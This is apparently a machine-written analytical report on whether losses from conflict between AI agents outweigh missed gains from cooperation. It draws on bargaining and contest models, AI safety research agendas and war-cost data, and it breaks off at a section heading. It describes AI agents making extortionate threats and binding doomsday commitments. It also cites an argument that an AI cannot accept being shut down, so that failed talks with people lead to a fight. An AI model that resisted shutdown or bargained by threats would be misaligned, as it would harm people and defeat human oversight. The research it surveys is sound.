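# Whether losses from catastrophic AI conflict outweigh forgone gains from cooperation

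## The claim and who makes it

An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals with some independence, usually on behalf of a person or an organisation. Agents that work for different people tend to have goals that partly overlap and partly conflict, so they have to bargain, and bargaining can fail. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, hold that the losses from catastrophic conflict between advanced AI agents outweigh the gains that agents forgo when they merely fail to cooperate. We call this the asymmetry claim.

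Suppose one company's agent has a month of spare computing time and would sell it for anything above $4 million, and another company's agent would pay up to $6 million. Each holds out for a better price, so the trade falls through and the machines sit idle for the month. The companies miss $2 million in gains they could have shared, but each is otherwise where it was before the talks.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni describes two agents bargaining over the values of a successor more powerful than either of them. One demands a half share and refuses to accept less. The other demands 80 percent and has bound itself to trigger a doomsday device if it is refused. Because the demands are incompatible, the device goes off.

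Both stories count as bargaining as DiGiovanni uses the word in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, where it covers every effort to settle who gets which resources. The parties may be trading algorithms, opponents in a lawsuit, or rival states that are each building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task).

Conflict here means an interaction in which agents harm each other or destroy resources, such as a war. Peaceful non-agreement means that agents reach no deal but leave each other alone, as the computing companies did. A threat is a declared intention to do harm unless the target complies. It becomes an executed threat when the target refuses and the threatener carries it out. Many threats are never carried out, and some do good on balance, such as those a legal system relies on.

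Economists call an outcome Pareto-inefficient when some other outcome would leave someone better off and no one worse off. The idle computers and the doomsday device both fit that description. Executed threats usually do too, since the threatener gives something up to do the harm and may face retaliation. The term covers both a missed trade and a war because it doesn't measure how much better off the agents could have been. It also leaves out one kind of disaster. If an agent wants its rival to suffer, the rival's suffering is a gain for that agent, so an outcome can be efficient for the two of them and terrible for everyone else.

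Disvalue is anything that makes an outcome worse than nothing, such as suffering, as opposed to the mere absence of good things. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The asymmetry claim is associated with the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works to reduce s-risks. In December 2019, CLR began publishing an agenda on cooperation, conflict and transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The preface originally defined s-risks as events that cause vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. A reader objected that an intergalactic civilisation would meet this definition if it spent 0.01 percent of its resources on simulations that contain suffering. CLR has since changed the definition to refer to suffering that is significant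 relative to the future suffering one should expect and could do something about.

Suffering on this scale might come from malevolence, accident or conflict, and the Center ranked conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected of these sources. It worried most about threats against altruistic values, in which someone tries to extort a concession from people who care about suffering by threatening to create it. The Center thought that such threats, from powerful AI agents or from humans with AI help, might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It was comparing threats with other causes of suffering, not with missed trades.

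Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center, argued in the agenda's introduction that losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the actors become more capable. This is plausible for war, because stronger agents can destroy more. It seems about as plausible for trade, because stronger agents also have more to offer each other, and a missed deal is a bargaining failure too. The argument raises the stakes on both sides of the comparison, so it can't show by itself that either side is larger. From the start, Clifton also put more emphasis on losses being catastrophic than on conflict causing them. His potentially catastrophic "cooperation failures" included destructive conflict and coercion, but also social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. In a social dilemma, such as overfishing, each party does what suits it and all end up worse off.

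He discussed priorities further in a later overview of multi-agent research at the Center on Long-Term Risk. He argued that conflict is among the most plausible ways for astronomical amounts of suffering to come about. It can also pose an existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival or long-run prospects, directly or by worsening other such dangers. And it could waste so many resources that civilisation falls well short of its potential.

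Suffering is the only one of these harms that is disvalue in the strict sense. Waste, like the idle computers, means that good things never come to exist. A person who gives suffering no special weight could still accept the asymmetry claim because of waste or extinction, but they would have to believe that conflict destroys more than missed cooperation fails to create. Clifton offered no estimate of how the two compare. He called work on avoiding catastrophic conflict "more clearly important by downside-focused lights", meaning on views that put preventing very bad outcomes ahead of bringing about very good ones. He was less sure of its importance on mainstream longtermist views, which give great weight to the far future without that priority.

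Clifton also argued that preventing catastrophic conflict should, on the face of it, be easier than preventing it and also securing everything else that people want from AI. He raised two objections to this argument. The best way to reduce conflict may be general work on cooperation, or on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). And keeping an AI from catastrophic conflict after alignment has already failed may be harder than making that failure less likely in the first place. He still thought that working directly on preventing catastrophic conflict was worth exploring, partly because so few people had tried it.

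He named several reasons why intelligent agents might fight, such as private information about strength and binding demands that clash, and thought these made conflict more likely than many longtermists appreciate. But he didn't try to show that catastrophic conflict is likely. He acknowledged that some very smart people disagree, and for the rest of the overview he assumed a chance high enough to warrant concern. In 2022, he and two co-authors wrote a series of posts on when technical work can reduce conflict between AGIs. They also assumed that expected losses from catastrophic conflict are high enough to be worth thinking about at all, and said they would not argue for this there. They expected the real disagreements to be quantitative, about how likely and how large different conflicts would be and how well particular interventions work.

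This is a reasonable working assumption for specialists, but it is much weaker than the asymmetry claim. Losses from conflict can be well worth thinking about even if they are smaller than the gains agents miss by not cooperating.

### A wider aim

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, published a year after the Center's preface, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research field with a different emphasis. They wanted AI research to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare at every scale, from driving on motorways and scheduling meetings to commerce, peace and preparing for pandemics. One of their examples is a self-driving car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A second car would make room only if the first could credibly promise to keep moving and not stay in the second car's lane. This example involves no danger of war, only a small gain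 available many times a day on every busy road.

They also listed problems with stakes in the trillions of dollars or millions of lives. The list includes disarmament and avoiding nuclear war, but also problems in which no one attacks anyone, such as climate change, global commerce and pandemic preparedness. COVID-19, their main global example, killed millions of people and, by their estimate, did tens of trillions of dollars in economic damage. They blamed the world's poor preparation partly on failures to cooperate on vaccine development, disease surveillance and shared reserves of supplies.

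The pandemic complicates a simple version of the asymmetry claim. Governments that fail to pool vaccine research are in peaceful non-agreement, like the idle computers, but a great many people can still die as a result. One can't assume that missed cooperation means small losses and conflict means catastrophe. Dafoe and colleagues gave no figure for how much of the pandemic's toll better cooperation would have prevented.

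They did see danger in cooperation itself. Some of the skills that make agents good at cooperating lie close to the skills of coercion: an agent that can make a binding promise can often make a binding threat. But they treated this as a downside to study and manage, and did not make the prevention of conflict the field's first task. Their programme has had money behind it. GovAI, in its summary of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, credits the paper with the creation of a $15 million foundation to support work on these problems. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Dafoe worked.)

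The Cooperative AI Foundation later published a long survey of what can go wrong between AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents whose goals differ, and collusion where people would rather the agents competed. It defines conflict very broadly, as any Pareto-inefficient outcome in a setting where interests partly overlap. This includes wars, lawsuits, the exhaustion of a shared fishery, and a race to the bottom on legislation.

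Under that definition, the companies with the idle computers were in conflict. The asymmetry claim then becomes impossible to state, because it compares conflict with missed gains, and missed gains now count as conflict. Hammond and colleagues note in a footnote that others use the word more narrowly. They had a good reason to use it broadly, since they wanted a single term for every failure between agents with mixed motives. But it would be a misreading to take their warnings about "conflict" as support for the asymmetry claim. They discuss military escalation and extortion, and call military uses perhaps the most worrying, yet they never rank losses from fighting above forgone gains. They also say that they almost entirely neglect the upsides of systems with many agents. Clifton is one of many co-authors, which doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

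The Center on Long-Term Risk has stayed close to its original concern. In its review of 2025, it described its research as primarily about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation where powerful AI systems interact. It now runs two main agendas, DiGiovanni's and one on the personas that language models take on. According to the Center's *Research* page, its 2020 agenda remains influential, especially on DiGiovanni's work.

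His subject is safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, agents might agree to make the same demands as before but, if talks fail, to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The improvement in the doomsday example is more modest. Both agents still refuse to yield and then try to seize control, but without doomsday devices. They still fight, so neither gets what a negotiated successor would have brought. The technique makes failure less harmful without changing the agents' demands or requiring them to agree on a fair split. Working on it is an obvious choice for a researcher who accepts the asymmetry claim, but a strange one for a researcher who cares most about gains from trade.

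DiGiovanni grants that advanced AIs will probably adopt such arrangements without outside help, but he worries about the chance that they won't. He imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Careless early commitments by AIs or people could also rule out a safe Pareto improvement later. He argues that even a moderate reduction in the chance of such failures is worth working for because the conflicts have large stakes. Like Clifton, he assumes the large stakes, and he has said that he wrote the agenda for readers who already share the Center's priorities.

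### Three readings

"Conflict matters more" can mean several things, and the arguments above slide between them.

The claim can be about single events, meaning that a catastrophic conflict destroys more value than a missed deal forgoes. This is trivially true if the comparison is between a doomsday device and some idle computers, but it may well be false if the comparison is between a border skirmish fought by drones and a failure to pool vaccine research. The per-event reading is interesting only when the comparison is like for like, such as between what two given agents would lose by fighting and what the same two would lose by walking away from a deal.

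It can also be a claim about expected loss, which depends on both the size of each failure and how often it occurs. Suppose that a war causes a thousand times as much loss as a missed deal, and that agents miss ten thousand deals for every war they fight. Missed deals then account for ten times as much total loss as war. The Center's line about the largest sources of expected suffering is a claim of this type, though it covers only suffering. How much suffering should count against lost benefits is a moral question, so two people with identical forecasts can reach opposite conclusions.

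The claim can also be about priority, meaning that the next hour or dollar should go to preventing conflict. Clifton's point about tractability bears on this version, as does an objection he discussed in his overview, that people could leave the problem to more capable AI successors, which will be better at cooperating. He partly agreed, but replied that alignment might fail early, before anyone has trustworthy successors to hand the problem to, and that even well-aligned early systems would have to bargain with one another over the design of their successors.

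A reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, questioned the priority claim on different grounds, in comments beneath the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface. The reviewer thought it makes sense to focus on the Center's agenda if s-risks are far worse than every other existential danger. If they are only somewhat worse, other technical safety work looked better to the reviewer, because an AI that simply doesn't care about people seemed both a likelier failure and an easier one to work on. The reviewer was mainly comparing the Center's agenda with alignment work, and gave little weight to gains from trade between AI agents.

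The priority claim depends on which failures research can reduce, who is already working on them, and what AI systems will solve unaided. A person could believe that conflict accounts for most of the expected loss and still put the money elsewhere because they think nobody can do much about it. They could also fund work on conflict while believing it is a smaller problem, if it is cheap to fix. The per-event and expected-loss readings depend only on how large the losses are, how likely they are and how much each kind should count. The rest of this report tests these two readings.

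## How to compare a loss from conflict with a missed gain

Comparing a war with a missed deal requires valuing three outcomes for the same agents: the best agreement open to them, peaceful non-agreement, and conflict. The same evaluator must value all three, and could be one of the agents, a bystander, or someone who cares about everybody. Economists call these values utilities. They set the scale so that a 50% chance of 10 points, and otherwise nothing, is worth as much as a sure 5, which justifies multiplying values by probabilities.

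### The surplus and the loss

The cooperative surplus, S, is the value of the best agreement minus the value of peaceful non-agreement. Agents miss this gain when they walk away. The conflict loss, L, is the value of peaceful non-agreement minus the value of conflict. Agents lose this much when they fight instead of walking away.

For the two companies that failed to trade a month of computing time, an evaluator who adds up the companies' dollars can count the failed trade as zero and the successful one as $2 million, so S is $2 million. If the talks had turned hostile and each agent had sabotaged the other company's data centre, at a cost of $5 million to each company, L would be $10 million. But the companies would end up $12 million short of where a deal would have put them, because they would also have missed the $2 million gain from the trade.

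The same sum works for any pair of agents. The gap between the best agreement and conflict is the gap between agreement and peaceful non-agreement plus the gap between peaceful non-agreement and conflict, which is S + L. (If the agents fight for a while and then make a deal after all, they recover part of the surplus. That raises the value of conflict and so lowers L.)

The per-event reading of the asymmetry claim compares S + L, the shortfall from fighting, with S, the shortfall from walking away. It is true whenever conflict is worse than no deal, which makes L positive. This settles very little, because even a dollar's worth of damage would make the claim true. A more demanding version says that L alone is larger than S. That is true of the sabotaged data centres, but it doesn't follow from the algebra. The main dispute is therefore about how large and how likely the conflict losses and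 forgone gains are.

L can also be negative. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that states may prefer fighting when they would lose more by deterring an enemy forever than by trying to eliminate the threat. If a state loses 3 points a year to deterrence and would lose 40 in a war that ends the threat, the total loss from armed peace exceeds the loss from war in the fourteenth year. For a state in that position, the per-event reading is false.

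Trade scholars have long used the idea that war forfeits the surplus. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes a common argument that trade supports peace because states that fight also lose their trade, which raises the opportunity cost of war. It also reports the objection that a state with more to lose may become cautious, and its enemy may then escalate more readily, so the net effect on the chance of war could go either way. S and the probability of conflict therefore aren't independent, since agents with more to gain from each other lose more when they fight and may also fight more or less often.

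### The expected shortfall

Let p_n be the probability that bargaining ends in peaceful non-agreement and p_c the probability that it ends in conflict. Otherwise the agents reach the best agreement. On average they fall short of it by

expected shortfall = p_n × S + p_c × (S + L).

The first term is the contribution from missed agreements, and the second is the contribution from conflict. The formula omits mediocre agreements, which are common in practice and would add another term.

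Suppose that peaceful non-agreement leaves the agents S points short of the best agreement, and that conflict loses them a further L points, with S + L = 1,000. Suppose also that 30 percent of bargains end in peaceful non-agreement. If S is 10, missed agreements add 0.3 × 10 = 3 points to the expected shortfall, and conflict adds more than that if its probability exceeds 0.3 percent. If S is 500, missed agreements add 150 points, and conflict adds more only if its probability exceeds 15 percent. A 1 percent chance of conflict adds 10 points in both cases, which is 77 percent of the total expected shortfall when S is 10 and 6 percent when S is 500.

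War is equally far from the best agreement in both cases, but the value of peace without a deal differs. When S is 10, it gets the agents 99 percent of the way from war to the best agreement, and when S is 500 it gets them halfway. So a person who thinks war is very bad can still reject the asymmetry claim if they think peace without cooperation is also a poor outcome, as it was for countries that failed to prepare together for a pandemic.

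In general, conflict accounts for the larger share when p_c / p_n is greater than S / (S + L). With S at 10, the break-even point is one conflict for every hundred missed agreements. With S at 500, it is one conflict for every two missed agreements.

The second term counts the surplus that fighting agents forfeit as a loss from conflict, but one could equally count it as a forgone gain, since the agents failed to cooperate. The total stays the same, but it splits into (p_n + p_c) × S for all the forgone surplus and p_c × L for the damage. With S at 10, this raises the break-even probability only from 0.30 to 0.31 percent. With S at 500, L is also 500, so the damage can never exceed the forgone surplus, however likely conflict becomes.

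Which version to use depends on what would happen in place of the war. Preventing the war is worth S + L if the agents would have made the best deal, but only L if they would have made no deal.

Real conflicts between states show how much frequency can matter. Coe and Dalton (2023) compared the cost of wars with the cost of arming for them. Wars do enormous damage but are very rare, while almost all states arm almost all the time, usually at a small cost relative to their economies. They estimate that arming cost humanity at least three times as much as war did between 1960 and 2008. Those years include no world war or nuclear war, either of which could have reversed the result. Some of the arming may also have kept the peace, so the spending may not all have been wasted.

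The formula describes a single pair of agents or a set of similar bargains. A total for the world would require applying it to each kind of bargain and adding up the results, because the agents that bargain over computing time are mostly not the ones that could fight a catastrophic war.

### Fearon's bargaining range

The best-known model of bargaining before a war comes from the political scientist James Fearon. His 1995 paper, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states that know war is destructive don't agree on its likely result and skip the fighting. Even a state that expects to gain from a war would do better to get the same result without the losses from fighting.

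Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, A loses c_A from fighting and B loses c_B. If the whole prize is worth 1, A expects p − c_A from war and B expects 1 − p − c_B. If neither state minds risk, A prefers any share above p − c_A to war, and B prefers any division that gives A less than p + c_B. Every division between those two points is better than war for both. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and its width is c_A + c_B, the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

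In his own illustration, two parties can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. War is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so neither should accept less than $30 in the bargaining. Both prefer a split to war if it gives each of them more than $30. The bargaining range therefore runs from $30 to $70, and its width of $40 equals the total the two sides would spend on fighting.

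The parties share $100 if they agree and have $60 between them, after costs, if they fight. The $40 they gain by agreeing is the same $40 they lose by fighting, because war is the disagreement point in this example (what each party gets if bargaining fails). They can't walk away without either agreeing or fighting. Without that third outcome, S and L can't be separated, and the model gives only their sum. A wide bargaining range therefore can't show that avoiding conflict matters more than achieving cooperation.

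Fearon's result depends on three assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, neither state likes gambling for its own sake, and the states can divide the prize. Powell later argued that the losses from fighting leave a bargaining range even when the prize is indivisible or the states like risk, and that the difficulty is in keeping to the bargain. Fearon's main explanations for war, private information and promises that nobody can enforce, affect how likely states are to fail to settle within that range, but not how much is lost if they go to war.

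The width of the range is also a poor guide to the size of a catastrophe, partly because Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes. A range of 0.4 means two-fifths of whatever the states are fighting over, which could be a fishing ground or most of a continent. He notes that costs can be large in this sense even when neither side expects much damage, because winning is worth little.

The other is that the parties can't divide more than there is. If the cost of fighting in the example rises from $20 to $500 each, war is worth −$450 to each side, and both prefer any split of the $100 to war. The range of splits they both prefer is then $100 wide, although the war would cost them $1,000 in total. Once the cost passes $50 a side, further damage doesn't widen the range. Most of the wars that the asymmetry claim is based on would cost far more than that.

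### What to measure from

Powell's version of the model has the third outcome. Each state already holds some of the territory, and if talks fail and nobody attacks, each keeps what it has. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this version to humans and AI systems. In his example each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 percent of the resources, so war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. Any deal that gives one side between 0.4 and 0.6 is better than war for both, and the width of the range is 0.2, the share that war would destroy. (Goldstein gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the second side's value for war. The first side's maximum share is 1 minus that figure.)

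In this model, a deal transfers resources between the two sides without creating any. An evaluator who adds up the two shares gets 1 for the status quo, 1 for any agreement and 0.8 for war. S is therefore zero and L is 0.2, so conflict accounts for the entire shortfall, however rarely it happens. The asymmetry claim holds here only because the model contains no gains from trade to miss, so the result isn't evidence that such gains are small.

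The $100 example shows how much this choice matters. The table keeps the value of a deal at $100 and the value of war at $60, and changes only what happens when talks fail and nobody attacks.

| If talks fail and nobody attacks | Combined value of no deal | S | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps $50 that it already holds | $100 | $0 | $40 |
| Each side keeps $50 but spends $15 guarding it | $70 | $30 | $10 |
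| The money stays frozen and neither side can use it | $0 | $100 | −$60 |

S + L is $40 in every row, as in Fearon's original. But in the first row the entire $40 is conflict loss, and in the second most of it is missed cooperation. In the third, fighting is better than a stalemate.

The second row may be the most realistic. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) models two states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Fearon argues that arming to deter an attack makes the status quo less valuable to a state, which affects the security of others. Wary rivals therefore lose something even when they fail to agree but stay at peace. An analyst who ignores this loss while counting all the losses from war will make S too small and L too large by the same amount. The same could be true of AI agents that have to devote a lot of resources to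 monitoring each other.

We should also distinguish peaceful non-agreement from a world in which the parties never met. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) calls that world the no-interaction baseline and separates it from the disagreement point. The two differ when one party can make the other worse off. Suppose people have 100 units of welfare before powerful AI arrives, would drop to 60 if bargaining with it failed, and can get at most 70 in a deal. The deal gains them 10 compared with the disagreement point but leaves them 30 worse off than if they had never met the AI. This can happen without any violent conflict, and there may be no other deal that would make both sides better off. If we used 100 as the value of peaceful non-agreement, S would be −30, and we would count the best available agreement as a loss.

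The drop to 60 could also happen without a war. Mohseni notes that an AI could reduce what people have by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. So peaceful non-agreement has to mean what would happen if the agents met, made no deal and refrained from harming each other, including any losses from living side by side, rather than the world before they met.

Some pairs of agents may have no such option. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans will rationally want to shut down and replace AIs whose goals they don't want, and that an AI can't achieve its goal once shut down. If people can't accept leaving an AI running and the AI can't accept being turned off, failed talks lead to a fight. Fearon's original model then applies, and the question of whether L is larger than S has no answer for that pair.

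### Whose values count

Since S and L are differences between outcomes, they don't depend on where an evaluator puts zero. In the first break-even case, one person might score the best agreement, peaceful non-agreement and conflict as 1,000, 990 and 0. Another might score them as 10, 0 and −990. Both get an S of 10 and an L of 990. Multiplying all the scores by seven would leave L 99 times as large as S and the break-even probability unchanged. Whether conflict counts as "worse than nothing" does depend on the zero, so that description alone doesn't show which side of the comparison is larger. People who think suffering should count for more have to reflect that in the differences between their scores.

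This method works for one evaluator at a time. Fearon gives each state a utility of 1 for getting everything and 0 for getting nothing. That scale is fine for predicting what each state will do, but it doesn't make a loss of 0.2 to one state equal to a loss of 0.2 to the other, since one might be fighting for its survival and the other for a slightly better harbour. Mohseni similarly warns that a measure of how much an AI cares about people is meaningful only relative to the units chosen for each side's payoffs. Adding up the values of several agents requires a welfare standard, which is a rule for how much each agent's gains and losses count.

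The rule for weighting the agents can determine whether S or L is larger. Suppose that one agent would lose 10 points from a missed deal and a second would lose 90, while fighting would add a loss of 90 for the first and 10 for the second. With equal weights, S and L are both 100. If the first agent counts double, S is 110 and L is 190. If the second counts double, S is 190 and L is 110.

Many of the people a war harms take no part in the bargaining. Fearon mentions leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, but he concentrates on states that act as one. Economists Baliga and Sjostrom start by observing that war destroys assets and creates suffering. In the bargaining model, suffering lowers the value of war only to the extent that whoever decides on war cares about it. The loss from fighting to the two sides may therefore be far smaller than the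 loss to everyone.

The gap could be even wider with AI agents. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton counts a conflict as costly only if all the agents involved would have preferred some other outcome. By that definition, a war that is terrible for people may not count as costly if one agent welcomes its rival's losses, or would rather punish the rival forever than accept any settlement but its own. Clifton thinks conflict is quite unlikely to cost an agent literally nothing, but he worries about milder forms of these preferences because they shrink the range of deals that agents prefer to fighting.

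In the $100 example, suppose each party dislikes a dollar in its rival's hands half as much as it likes a dollar in its own. War is then less bad for each party, because its rival's losses partly make up for its own. Each will refuse any share below about $43, and the bargaining range shrinks from $40 to about $13. If they dislike the rival's dollars as much as they like their own, no split is better than war for both. War still destroys $40 in every case, so the loss to a bystander who values the money is the same however the parties feel about each other. For most of his analysis, Mohseni goes further and assumes that people lose something from conflict and the AI loses nothing, arguing that any fixed amount of damage becomes trivial to an AI that can produce enough.

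The evaluator's values affect S just as much. Suppose two AIs with goals that no human shares could profit greatly from trading with each other. To a person who is indifferent to those goals, their missed deal is no loss, while a war between them that kills bystanders is a disaster. That person can accept the asymmetry claim about these two AIs without estimating the gains from trade. Those gains do matter if the AIs work for people. Salib and Goldstein observe that two AIs could come into conflict even if each were perfectly aligned with its own group of humans, because the groups are in conflict. S must then include everything the two groups would have gained from a deal.

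## How much value a war between AI agents could destroy

Rivals in a war use up resources on fighting, wreck some of what they are fighting over, harm bystanders, and may do irreparable damage. How much AI agents would lose in these ways is an open question. In his overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton says research could, among other things, provide a better idea of the losses to expect from failed bargaining. Fearon's model doesn't help much here because it takes the losses from fighting as given. Economists also have contest models, in which rivals choose how much to spend on winning.

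### Spending on the fight

The standard contest model comes from Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied rent-seeking, which is spending money to capture wealth instead of creating it. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same idea applies to battles, lawsuits, strikes and rivalry between siblings. In the model's simplest version, a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the rivals' total spending.

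Suppose two AI agents are fighting over a prize worth $100, and each agent's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If each spends $25, neither gains by changing its spending. One more dollar would raise an agent's chance from 1 in 2 to 26 in 51, which is worth only about 98 cents. One dollar less would lower its chance to 24 in 49, a loss of about $1.02. Together they spend $50, so the fight destroys half the prize's value.

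The same reasoning works for any number of equal rivals. If the prize is worth V and the rivals spend X in total, a rival that spends x expects to end up with V·x/X − x. Another dollar raises its chance of winning by (X − x)/X², so it stops spending when V(X − x)/X² = 1. With n equal rivals, X is nx, which gives

x = V(n − 1)/n² for each rival, and X = V(n − 1)/n for all of them together.

Two rivals use up half the prize's value fighting over it, and ten use up 90 percent. If the prize is $100, each of the ten spends $9 for a one-in-ten chance of winning it, and so gains $1 on average. Each would have had $10 if they had split the prize without fighting.

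*Economics of Conflict*, a survey by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, uses a formula that raises each side's spending to a power m before comparing the two. For m up to 1, two equal rivals together waste m/2 of the prize's value, or a quarter of it when m is 0.5. When m is low, the winner depends more on luck and less on extra weapons. AI agents might leave less to luck than human armies do, in which case they would waste more. But this is only a formula, and when they wrote the survey, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of how spending affects the chance of victory.

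The model also assumes that the rivals are identical, don't mind risk, choose their spending at the same time, and can't make an enforceable deal. It assumes that each unit of fighting costs as much as the last, and that the money spent comes from outside the prize and is lost whoever wins. Some of these assumptions raise the estimated loss. For example, if each additional dollar matters less to the rivals than the one before, they spend less relative to the prize when it is large than when it is small.

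Hirshleifer objected that peace is impossible in Tullock's model. If neither side spends anything, they share the prize, but then either could win all of it by spending a cent. He proposed a formula based on the difference between the two sides' spending instead of the ratio, so that a side that spends nothing still has some chance of winning. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 100 and one unit of spending raises a side's chance of winning by at most one percentage point. A unit of spending therefore never gains a side more than it costs, so neither side arms and each keeps 50.

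The 90 percent figure for ten rivals depends on the ratio formula too. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, by Ewerhart and Sun, shows that with many players and the difference formula, at most one player spends anything unless luck plays only a small part.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suits an open battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference formula suits wars with refuges, poor information and victors who get tired. Machines don't get tired, which favours the ratio formula. But an AI agent that can hide copies of itself in many data centres has excellent refuges and might keep something even after a defeat, which favours the difference formula. We can't tell from these models how much value AI rivals would destroy, but the models do show that rivals could destroy most of a prize's value without any of them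 making a mistake.

Conflict can also waste resources beyond the prize. In a second model from *Economics of Conflict*, each side divides its resources between weapons and production, and the two then fight over everything that both have produced. The model implies that two equally productive rivals, with m at 1, each turn half of their resources into weapons, so half of everything they own is wasted. Neary's *A comparison of rent-seeking models and economic models of conflict* (1997) found that models of conflict tend to involve relatively more spending on taking wealth from others than the basic rent-seeking model does.

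Not all of this spending belongs in L, the conflict loss, because rivals may also arm in peacetime. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's basic model, rivals spend the same amount on arms whether they fight or divide the prize under the threat of conflict, so L includes only the damage from the fighting itself.

### Destruction and its limit

Most real fights also damage the prize. *The theory of contests*, a survey by Luis Corchón, allows for this by letting the prize's size depend on what the contestants do. Suppose fighting destroys half of a $100 prize and both rivals know this in advance. They are then competing for $50, so they spend $25 between them, leaving $25, a quarter of the original value. If they don't expect the damage, they spend $50 between them on a prize that turns out to be worth $50, leaving nothing. Rivals who expect the damage fight less hard, but they still end up worse off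 than if the prize had survived intact.

A war that only destroys things can't take more from the parties than they would have had in peace without a deal. If an empty world is worth zero and peace without a deal is worth 100 points, then L, the loss from war, is at most 100. S, the cooperative surplus, has no such limit, because an agreement can create things that wouldn't otherwise have existed. If the best agreement is worth 250, S is 150, which is more than such a war could destroy. In general, S exceeds L whenever cooperation would more than double what the parties would have had in peace without a deal.

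The limit holds only if a war can't lead to an outcome worse than an empty world. That assumption fails if agents create suffering on purpose, for example by carrying out threats.

The limit can also be used to calculate how often wars would have to happen for the asymmetry claim to be true of expected losses. The table assumes that war destroys everything, which is the case most favourable to the claim. Peace without a deal is worth 100 in every row. If the number of wars per hundred missed agreements exceeds the figure in the last column, war accounts for most of the expected shortfall.

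| Value of the best agreement | S | L if war destroys everything | Break-even number of wars per 100 missed agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 9 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90 |

Even rare wars of annihilation lose more value overall than missed deals if cooperation would add only 1 percent to what the parties have. If cooperation would multiply what they have by ten, such wars would have to be almost as common as missed deals to lose more.

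Most wars destroy much less than everything. The loss from a partial war exceeds the forgone gain from cooperation only if the war destroys a larger share of total value than cooperation would have added. Losing 20 percent of everything is worse than missing a 10 percent gain but not as bad as missing a 30 percent gain.

An evaluator who cares about everyone has to apply the limit to everyone the war can affect. Two agents that together own 1 percent of the world could start a war that kills everyone else, and L would then be up to 100 times what the two agents own.

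### What human wars have cost

The best recent estimates of the economic cost of war come from Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of War*. They identified 694 cases since 1870 in which a war began on some country's soil, including civil and colonial wars. For wars between states, they used the locations of 1,737 battles to determine where the fighting took place. They measured each war's intensity by dividing the number of dead, wounded, missing and captured by the country's prewar population, and tracked how far the economy departed from its earlier trend.

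In a war of average intensity, with casualties of 2 percent of the population, output in the country where it is fought is almost 10 percent below trend after about four years and about 5 percent below after eight. Output takes about 12 years to recover, although half of the wars last no more than two years. Prices end up about 20 percent higher than they would have been.

If output falls and recovers in a straight line between those points, the country loses about 60 percent of one year's output. A deal that permanently raised output by 2 percent would make up for this in 30 years. So an average war isn't obviously a larger economic loss than a missed opportunity for lasting cooperation. This comparison leaves out the lives lost, which for most people are the main reason to avoid war. Federle and colleagues also warn that output can rise in wartime, because more people go to work, while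 welfare falls.

The estimate depends heavily on which wars are in the sample. An early draft (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2024) covered large wars between states and estimated that output fell by 30 percent. A September 2024 draft covered interstate wars and estimated a fall of 20 percent. The published figure is lower partly because about two-thirds of the cases are civil wars and other non-interstate wars, which tend to be less intense. Only 220 of the 694 cases had both population and price data for the war's first year. The missing cases may include some of the worst, since collapsing states don't keep good statistics.

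Causation could also run from economic trouble to war. Civil wars tend to follow rising inflation and slowing growth, but interstate wars don't. When Federle and colleagues looked only at interstate wars and dropped six that had short-term economic motives, their results barely changed.

Countries that take no part in a war can also lose from it. If a country's imports from the war zone were worth 3 percent of its GDP, its output falls by about 2 percent. Countries that neither import from the war zone nor border it seem largely unaffected. A 2 percent loss is small, but many countries can suffer it. Suppose the country at war makes up 3 percent of the world economy and loses a tenth of its output, while trading partners that make up 30 percent of the world economy lose 2 percent of theirs. Together the partners lose twice as much as the country at war.

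Countries that fight only on foreign soil do much better. Their output doesn't fall on average, presumably because military spending sustains it. Winning also helps, but countries that win a war on their own soil still lose output. Similarly, an AI agent whose hardware is far from the fighting could lose little in a war while the people who live nearby lose a great deal.

### Rare, very large wars

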